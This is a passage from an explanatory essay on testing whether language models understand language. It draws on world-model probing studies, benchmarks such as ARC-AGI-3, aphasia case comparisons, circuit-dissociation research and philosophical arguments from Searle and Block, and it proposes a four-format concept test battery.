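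The study also included a five-position corridor like the one above, with an extra move for staying put. Every network's first choice of move was always legal. The researchers then gave the networks small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for giving the same answer to histories that ended in the same place and 0.68 for distinguishing histories that ended in different places. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92, so the weakness depends partly on the network's design.

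Networks were more likely to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves, such as the three middle positions in the corridor. Training had rewarded them for predicting the next move, and they had learned mainly the distinctions they needed to do that.

### Kepler's model instead of Newton's

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. A network could predict orbits by continuing an ellipse, without representing force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in their own networks.

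Liu and colleagues first identified a likely handicap in the 2025 network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training it had no information that token 3,000 was close to token 3,001. Even after training, its internal map of space was badly distorted. They gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors to the training positions so that the networks would learn to recover from mistakes.

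They also varied how many past positions they gave each network. A probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from networks given 100 positions, and the force almost perfectly from networks given two. In each case, it recovered the other quantity less well. Networks given more positions made more accurate long-range predictions.

The second result is less surprising than it sounds, because a network that predicts accurately from two positions almost has to compute something equivalent to the force. The two positions show where a planet would go if it continued in a straight line, and the force determines how far the planet bends away from that line.

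The first result is more relevant to the earlier study. A network that fails a test for Newton's model may have a different model that is also correct, if less general. The definition of a world model requires a tester to specify the states in advance, so a poor score shows only that the network did not use those states. However, this does not show that the 2025 network had a correct model, because Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in redesigned networks.

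### Othello networks with a board inside

The best-known evidence that networks can build an internal model comes from the game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move can change the color of discs already there. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The lists name only the squares, so the network had to infer the color of the disc on each one.

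The researchers trained a probe that read the board position from the network's internal activity with high accuracy. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats accurate readings for new games as strong evidence that such a network tracks the board. But the taxi study showed that information a probe can read from a network doesn't necessarily guide what the network does.

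In the next experiment, the researchers changed the network's internal activity to match a slightly different board, and its predicted moves changed accordingly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats such changes as evidence that the representation of the board helps cause the predicted moves.

The researchers had used a complex probe because a simple one did poorly at classifying squares as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that a simple probe worked well if it classified them as "mine", "yours" or "empty", because the network had recorded each disc relative to the player whose turn it was. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a simple probe worked even on a one-layer network. When a probe fails, the information may be absent, or researchers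 may have looked for it in the wrong form.

The 2024 study applied its own measures to two of the original Othello networks, which earlier tests had rated about equally. The network trained on randomly generated games scored 98% for compression and at least 99% for both precision and recall on the distinction measure. The one trained on championship games scored 0% for compression, with 65% precision and 27% recall for distinction. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones, the first network still completed 97% of games legally, and the second completed 5%.

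Training on random sequences produced a more coherent network in both the Othello and taxi studies. Expert games and efficient routes cover only a small part of what the rules allow, and a network can predict them well while learning little about the rest. Random sequences also reach the same position in many different ways.

A network with a usable internal board may not use it for every task. On the 2025 study's small new tasks, the transformer trained on Othello was no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer for the same board (0.70 against 0.71). But when the researchers gave it many examples and asked which player had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained network, so its training had taught it something useful about the board. Changing a network's internal board shows that the network uses it to predict moves, but not that it would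 use it for every question about the game.

### Puzzles and physics for large models

Chatbots learn from far more varied text than the taxi model did, but their good answers can also hide inconsistencies. Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. When two different sets of clues leave the same arrangements possible, a model should accept the same further clues after either set. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score, which measures this consistency, was 21%. A version of Qwen 1.5 had the best score, 53%.

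A model failed if it judged even one of five further clues inconsistently, so a model that judged 73% of such clues consistently would pass only about 21% of the time (0.73⁵). The compression score therefore exaggerates the gap between solving the puzzles and judging clues consistently. The gap is still real, and it resembles the one between defining a concept and applying it in the study of Potemkin understanding.

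The 2025 study tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on orbits. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt called the forces only "outcomes", so a model had to infer that Newton's law applied before it could use it. A model that could state the law might still fail because it didn't retrieve it for this task. A tester could check for this by stating in the prompt that the outcomes are forces.

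### Games with no instructions

Another drawback of testing large models on familiar domains is that their training data may describe those domains. Researchers can avoid this by inventing small worlds and letting the model learn how they work.

For *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) created 43 such worlds on grids of colored squares. People and models first explored a world with no goal or score. They then had to fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when a rule had changed, or bring the grid into a given arrangement. These tasks require knowledge of how the world works that a player could not get just by learning to win.

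The study compared 517 people with five leading models of the time, including o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better in every type of task. However, the comparison favors people, because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts, while each model had only one attempt.

How they explored is more informative. People reset every world at least once and often repeated the same actions afterward, which is a sensible way to check a hypothesis. Claude never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. The models also tended to keep their inferred rules even when they noticed that later scenes contradicted them.

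Models have since improved greatly on this kind of test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of turn-based puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. People can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need on their first attempt, so blind trial and error lowers it.

At first, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. One common failure was "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly identified an action's effect but drew the wrong conclusion about the game.

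In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning.

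The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the test software (the "harness"). The software clearly matters, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled GPT-5.6's scores. But these settings don't supply the rules of any game. They let the model keep using what it has worked out, much as written notes help with a long series of swaps between boxes.

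In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further by having a model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the system scored 99% on the public games, although it replayed games with low scores and kept the better result.

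Such a program is a world model that anyone can read and test, whereas researchers had to reconstruct the taxi network's map from its mistakes. But the whole system produces the program, so the program's success shows that the model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game when it has room to write them down, not that its weights hold a similar representation of every subject it can discuss.

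### From small networks to large models

We can't infer much from the taxi network's failure rate about how a current chatbot would handle a detour. The network learned only from routes and had to give each direction without any intermediate reasoning. A current model has been trained on many kinds of text about Manhattan, and it can sketch the streets or write a route-finding program before it answers. Networks trained on random walks and random games did better, which also suggests that varied training helps, although varied text about many subjects doesn't necessarily cover any of them thoroughly.

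The argument about next moves applies to a model of any size. A long run of legal moves is weak evidence of a correct map whenever many different states allow the same moves, as in the tall version of Connect Four. Success in small puzzle games also doesn't show how consistent a model is about a city it knows only from text. A tester could check this by describing two routes to the same corner in separate conversations, then asking each time which turns are possible and how to get to the station if the next street is closed.

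## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to build a test from them

People with Wernicke's aphasia, people with semantic dementia and the woman with the isolated speech areas all produced well-formed speech that could make them seem to understand more than they did. The argument from such patients to language models has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people speak fluently and understand little.
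2. Evidence that does not establish understanding in a person does not establish it in a machine either.
3. So fluency alone does not show that a machine understands.

The conclusion leaves open how much any model understands, just as the existence of Wernicke's aphasia leaves open how much a fluent stranger understands.

The clinical evidence for the first premise is strong, but only if "fluency" means well-formed speech. Nobody with severe Wernicke's aphasia can correctly explain a tax form or find the error in an unfamiliar computer program, and current models do both. If "fluency" includes that kind of correctness, no patient supports the premise. The correctness of what a model writes is evidence separate from its fluency.

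The second premise is too strong as a general rule, because how well an observation supports a conclusion depends on the circumstances. A wet street is usually good evidence of rain, but not when a street-cleaning truck has just passed.

### How much fluency is worth as evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one explanation over another. For fluency, it is

P(fluent, if the speaker understands) / P(fluent, if the speaker does not).

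Fluency is good evidence of understanding in everyday life because people who do not understand speech are seldom fluent. Suppose, using invented figures, that 99% of adults who understand ordinary speech are fluent, but only 10% of those who understand little of it are, since most of them have conditions that also impair speaking. Fluency is then 9.9 times as common among those who understand. If the odds that a stranger understands were 99 to 1 before he spoke, a fluent sentence would raise them to about 980 to 1.

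In a clinic that treats only fluent aphasia, every patient speaks fluently, whether they understand much or little. The likelihood ratio for fluency is 1, so hearing another fluent sentence does not change the odds that a patient understands well.

Language models are more like patients in a language clinic than people on the street, because their fluency is weak evidence of understanding. Training rewards them directly for producing likely text, so a model that understood little would probably still write grammatically, as GPT-2 did. Anyone who thinks that grammatical text shows understanding in a model has to explain why a model without understanding would rarely produce it. It is easier to argue that such a model would rarely answer a new and difficult question correctly.

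The ratio also depends on the rival explanation. A reader who takes the first noun as the one doing the action will get "The man killed the lion" right, so a correct answer hardly separates him from someone who understands the sentence. On "The man was killed by the lion", he might be right 5% of the time, compared with 95% for someone who understands, which gives a ratio of 19. The same answer has a ratio of only 1.9 when the rival is a reader who guesses between two pictures.

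### Damaged speakers and trained models

Patients with acquired aphasia learned to speak while they could still understand. Their cases show that fluency can outlast understanding, but not that anyone can become fluent without it. Someone who thinks models understand language can therefore argue that learning to write well requires more understanding than continuing to speak well after a stroke.

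*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares grammar scores in the Pythia family of small language models with scores on everyday physics, tracking situations and spotting absurdities. Grammar improved early and leveled off, while the other abilities lagged. The largest model tested scored 82.4% on grammar and 75.7% on the rest. This 6.7-point gap means little by itself because the tests may differ in difficulty, but the order of improvement suggests that good grammar can develop before the other abilities.

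A patient's history also gives clinicians a reason to look for hidden knowledge. A retired sailor who cannot name an anchor almost certainly once could, so it makes sense to try a cue. A model has no such history and may never have learned the thing it fails to name.

Learning from text makes false credit more likely, because the training text contains many of the definitions, explanations and test answers that a questioner would take as signs of understanding. But text also describes the world, and a program can predict text better by tracking what the text describes. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models* that models form internal representations that are not apparent from the simple goal of predicting words. The Othello network's internal board is a clear example.

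Van Dijk and his co-authors also point out that people with severe aphasia can show thought without language, for instance by composing music, while researchers had to test models through text, so a model's failure could come from the wording or the reasoning. This was a serious limitation in 2023, but current models also interpret pictures, operate software and play games without instructions, so testers can now vary how much a task depends on language.

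Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, more broadly question the basis for comparing people and models. They describe errors they think no human speaker would make. In one, ChatGPT took a sentence about a child having breakfast with dirty socks to mean the child was eating the socks. The example is old, but the objection still matters for test design because foils based on patients' errors may miss the errors models make.

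These differences weaken the second premise, but they don't justify treating fluency as evidence of understanding. It is enough to hold the narrower premise that fluency shows understanding only where systems that lack understanding are seldom fluent. Nobody has shown that language models without understanding are seldom fluent.

### Whether form and function separate inside models

A battery that reports grammar and reasoning separately assumes that one can fail without the other. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for this separation in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They chose five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which box holds an apple.

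For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of internal connections that can do the task largely by itself. For example, they gave a model "The keys on the cabinet" but replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still gave "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit was mostly responsible for getting the verb right. They kept the smallest circuit they could find that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

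They then divided the number of connections two circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections that shared 20 would score 20/180, or 0.11, which was the median for pairs of one formal and one functional task. Pairs of formal tasks scored only slightly higher, at 0.15, so there was no single block of connections for grammar.

Formal and functional tasks separated more clearly when the researchers used the circuit for one task to perform another. On a scale where 1 is the full model's performance, the median score was 0.11 when both tasks were formal and 0.14 when both were functional. When one was formal and the other functional, the median was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which kind of task the circuit came from. All these scores are low, but when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks fell into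 one group.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found a much sharper separation in larger models. The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they disrupted the most important 0.1% of the neurons they examined. Disrupting the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by an average of 20.4%, and on tasks in the other three areas by less than 0.5%. The separation was weaker for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9% on other social reasoning tasks and 2.0% on tasks in the other areas.

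The results may differ from the earlier study's partly because of the choice of tasks. Five of the eight language tasks in the larger study concern some form of agreement, such as "this man" and "these men", and similar tasks are likely to share neurons. The larger study's models were also much bigger. In GPT-2, an older model in the same study that could not do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. So the finer divisions may appear only in models that can reason.

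*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) makes a comparison like the one with S.A. and the other men who could subtract without grammar. In five models, calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" used similar circuits. Spelling out the expression without calculating it used a different circuit. The circuit for deciding which part of an expression to calculate first could not analyze the structure of a sentence, and the circuit for sentence structure could not decide the order of calculation. The researchers caution that a few shared connections can matter a great deal, so low overlap does not prove independence.

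The method used to find a model's important units also matters. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, selected units that responded strongly to a type of task, much as brain researchers do with scans. Disabling weakly responding units sometimes harmed performance more than disabling the strongly responding ones. Units selected using mathematics tasks often affected reasoning about other people's minds more than units selected using tasks that require such reasoning.

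*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a similar problem with English and Chinese. Only 5 of 17 models showed a full double dissociation between the two languages, and the results depended on how the researchers measured importance. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that damaging specific parts of models causes aphasia-like failures, but that the parts involved in different types of failure overlap heavily.

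This is enough to justify scoring grammar and reasoning separately. A tester still has to measure both, because a fault in one doesn't guarantee that the other is intact.

### What a double dissociation can establish

Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, argues that a double dissociation supports separate mental components only if they are the best available explanation for it, and that it never proves they exist. Even the usual argument that a double dissociation can't be explained by a difference in difficulty holds only under a certain condition.

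Suppose that a patient with mild damage scores 90 on naming and 60 on matching, while one with severe damage scores 20 and 40. Each is better at a different task, yet a single kind of damage could explain both patients if naming withstands mild damage but collapses under severe damage. The psychologist Tim Shallice therefore required each patient to beat the other on one task. If more damage never improves a score, differences in a single kind of damage cannot explain this pattern, because the patient who is better at naming would need to have less damage than the other, and so would the patient who is better at matching. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a general version of this proof.

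Even when scores cross, they do not prove that the two tasks depend on separate parts. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a small network to form past tenses. They then trained two impaired versions, one with most of its connections missing and one that often failed to register the regular "-ed" ending, as in "liked".

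| Network | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections removed before training | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending missed 60% of the time | 38% | 97% |

A researcher who saw only the last two rows might infer separate systems for regular and irregular verbs, but the network had one system for both. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) reports a similar result for concrete and abstract words. Damage to one set of connections in a trained network mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to another mainly impaired concrete ones, although the network used both sets for every word.

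Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes some of them to the extreme cases that random damage occasionally produces. Davies describes a later test by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow, who made 13,720 damaged copies of one network, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By their strictest definition, 126 copies kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and one did the reverse.

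The chance that two copies picked at random would form a double dissociation is about 1.3 in a million, so luck would be a poor explanation for a double dissociation between two randomly chosen patients. But a researcher who searched the whole collection would certainly find such a pair. Journals tend to publish unusual patients, so a published double dissociation may be closer to the result of a search than to a random draw.

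Fluency is still not a reliable measure of comprehension. Broca's aphasia impairs fluency more than comprehension, while Wernicke's aphasia impairs comprehension but leaves speech fluent. This is true whether or not separate parts of the brain handle the two abilities.

Inferences about the parts depend on further assumptions. Davies sets out two, that healthy minds share the same basic structure and that damage removes components without adding new ones. Chatbots from different companies may not share a structure, so opposite strengths in two of them reveal little about how either works. Damaged copies of a single model meet both assumptions better than patients do, because the copies began identical and have had no time to adapt.

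### The cases side by side

A test can lead us to conclude that someone understands when they do not (false credit), or that they do not understand when they do (false denial). The table compares how earlier tests guarded against these errors.

| Case | Surface cue removed | Response required | Control | Error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Test | The situation and general knowledge | Touch or move tokens | Healthy people's scores | False credit |
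| Reversible sentences | Knowledge of what usually happens | Choose a picture | A picture with the roles reversed | False credit |
| Yes-or-no questions | The benefit of always saying yes | Answer two questions | Opposite correct answers | False credit |
| Isolated speech areas | A well-known continuation | Answer a question or follow a command | Accurate repetition, showing that she heard the words | False credit |
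| Words from autistic children's echoes | The parent's glance | Look at a picture | A related picture beside the right one | False denial |
| Pictured events in severe aphasia | None; the task removes the need to read | Judge whether an event is plausible | The same drawings with sentences | False denial |
| Cambridge Semantic Battery | Help available in only one kind of task | Name, match and associate | The same items in every task | Both |
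| Naming with cues | None; the examiner adds a hint | Complete the name | The hint without the picture | False denial, with a check on false credit |
| Reading tests | Clues in the questions and options | Answer with the passage | People who have not seen the passage | False credit |
| Route-finding network | The usual route | Finish the trip after a detour | The same kind of trip without detours | False credit |

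Tests mostly prevent false credit by removing help, and false denial by making it easier to respond. Each remedy can cause the opposite error. Some people with poor memories will fail commands that they understand if the commands have no redundancy, and a generous hint will let some people guess the answer. A battery therefore needs to test the same items in both harder and easier ways.

### A battery with four formats

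Suppose a tester chooses 50 common and 50 rare concepts and tests a model on each in four formats. Two formats require the model to state what the concept is, and two require it to use the concept. One of the concepts is "sublet", which means to rent out something one rents from someone else.

| Format | Item for "sublet" |
|---|---|
| State: define | Explain in a sentence what it means to sublet something. |
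| State: choose | Pick the right definition from four. The foils describe letting a room in one's own house, handing over a whole lease, and sharing a lease with a friend. |
| Use: sort | Ana rents a flat from Ben and lets it to Carl. Dev buys a flat from Ben and lets it to Carl. Which of them is subletting? Judge each case separately. |
| Use: change | Eva rents a market stall from the city and lets Finn have it on Sundays for a fee. Change one fact so that she is no longer subletting. |

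The model gets credit for the sorting item only if both judgments are right, as with paired yes-or-no questions. The market stall is a less typical thing to sublet than a flat. The tester writes the cases herself so that the model cannot have seen them. She also gives the battery to people, reports whether the model could take notes or search the web, and gives the model the multiple-choice items without the question.

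Three invented models each get 75% of the 400 items right. Model A fails the same 25 concepts in every format. Model B fails 25 items in each format, but its failures in one format are unrelated to those in another, and it gets most of the failed items right when given cues. Model C states every concept correctly but fails half of the items in each of the other two formats, and its failures in one are unrelated to those in the other.

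| Model | Each stating format | Each using format | Average | Concepts passed in all four formats | Concepts failed in all four formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.75⁴, or about 32% | 0.25⁴, or about 0.4% |
| C | 100% | 50% | 75% | 0.5², or 25% | 0% |

Models A and B have identical scores in every format, so only a comparison of individual concepts can tell them apart. With 75% in each format, the share of concepts passed in all four could be anything from 0% to 75%, depending on how much the failures overlap. Models B and C have similar shares, and with only 100 concepts the difference between 32% and 25% could easily be chance, but their format scores clearly distinguish them.

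Model A's pattern resembles semantic dementia and suggests that it lacks knowledge of 25 concepts. The tester can check this by giving the model a definition of each concept, then repeating the formats that require using the concepts, with new cases. If the model now passes, it lacked the information but could use it once given. If it still fails, the test items may be faulty, and she should see how people who know the concepts do on them. A real model would guess some answers, so its failures would be less regular than Model A's.

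Model B's recovery with cues suggests that it has most of the knowledge but does not retrieve it reliably. But random slips would give the same scores. Repeating the battery in new conversations would help separate these explanations. If different items fail each time, the problem is unstable retrieval or random slips. If the model keeps failing to define "sublet" but always sorts the cases correctly, the problem is specific to that combination of concept and format. The tester also has to try the cues without the questions.

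Model C looks like the models that defined concepts and then misused them. But using a concept may be harder than defining it for everyone, so the tester first needs scores from people who can define the same concepts. If they do much better than Model C, she can make up a concept that no training text defines, define it in the prompt and test it in all four formats. If the model uses the invented concept well, it can apply a definition it is given, and its earlier failures probably came from not retrieving the definitions it had learned during those tasks. If it restates the new definition and still misapplies it half the time, the difficulty is in applying definitions.

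The tester should also check whether Model C fails on the same concepts in both formats that require using the concept. If it did, it would pass 50% of concepts in all four formats instead of 25%, which would suggest that it cannot use particular concepts rather than that it is generally unreliable.

### Whether any behavior could settle the question

Some philosophers argue that no battery of this kind could establish understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules for matching and copying symbols and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that following a program cannot be enough for understanding, whatever answers it produces.

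One reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules, do everything in his head, and still not know what any of the symbols meant. Defenders of the reply say that this assumes what it is meant to prove, since a system that understands Chinese could exist in the man's head without his knowing it. Another reply is to connect the room to cameras and mechanical arms, so that its symbols are linked to real objects. Searle held that the cameras would only supply more symbols.

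Ned Block's objection, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is that intelligence depends partly on the internal process that produces a system's answers. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length and replies by looking up the next line. It would converse perfectly for that long without any intelligence of its own.

Such a machine could never exist. If a conversation had 100 points at which a speaker could sensibly go in any of ten directions, the machine would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A system that handles enough new cases must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Block needed the machine only to be conceivable, so this doesn't refute him, but it means behavior can be strong evidence about the systems people can build. Testers can also look inside those systems,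 as researchers did when they changed the Othello network's internal representation of the board.

Van Dijk and colleagues take a pragmatic view, drawing on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Richard Rorty. People attribute understanding to one another because it helps them predict behavior, and on this view it is reasonable to attribute understanding to a model when that helps in the same way. A battery would then directly test whether the attribution is useful. The obvious objection is that a useful attribution can be false. A chess player may predict a simple program's moves by supposing that it wants to protect its queen, but few people would conclude that the program wants anything.

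If Searle's argument succeeds, it shows that running a program is not enough for understanding, but it does not show what any particular person understands. Searle thought that understanding depends on the causal powers of brains. A man with Wernicke's aphasia has a human brain and may still not understand "touch your right ear with your left hand", so his doctors have to test him to find out. Someone who accepts Searle's argument will not count a model's success on the same kind of test as understanding, but still needs the test to find out what the model can do with the sentence.
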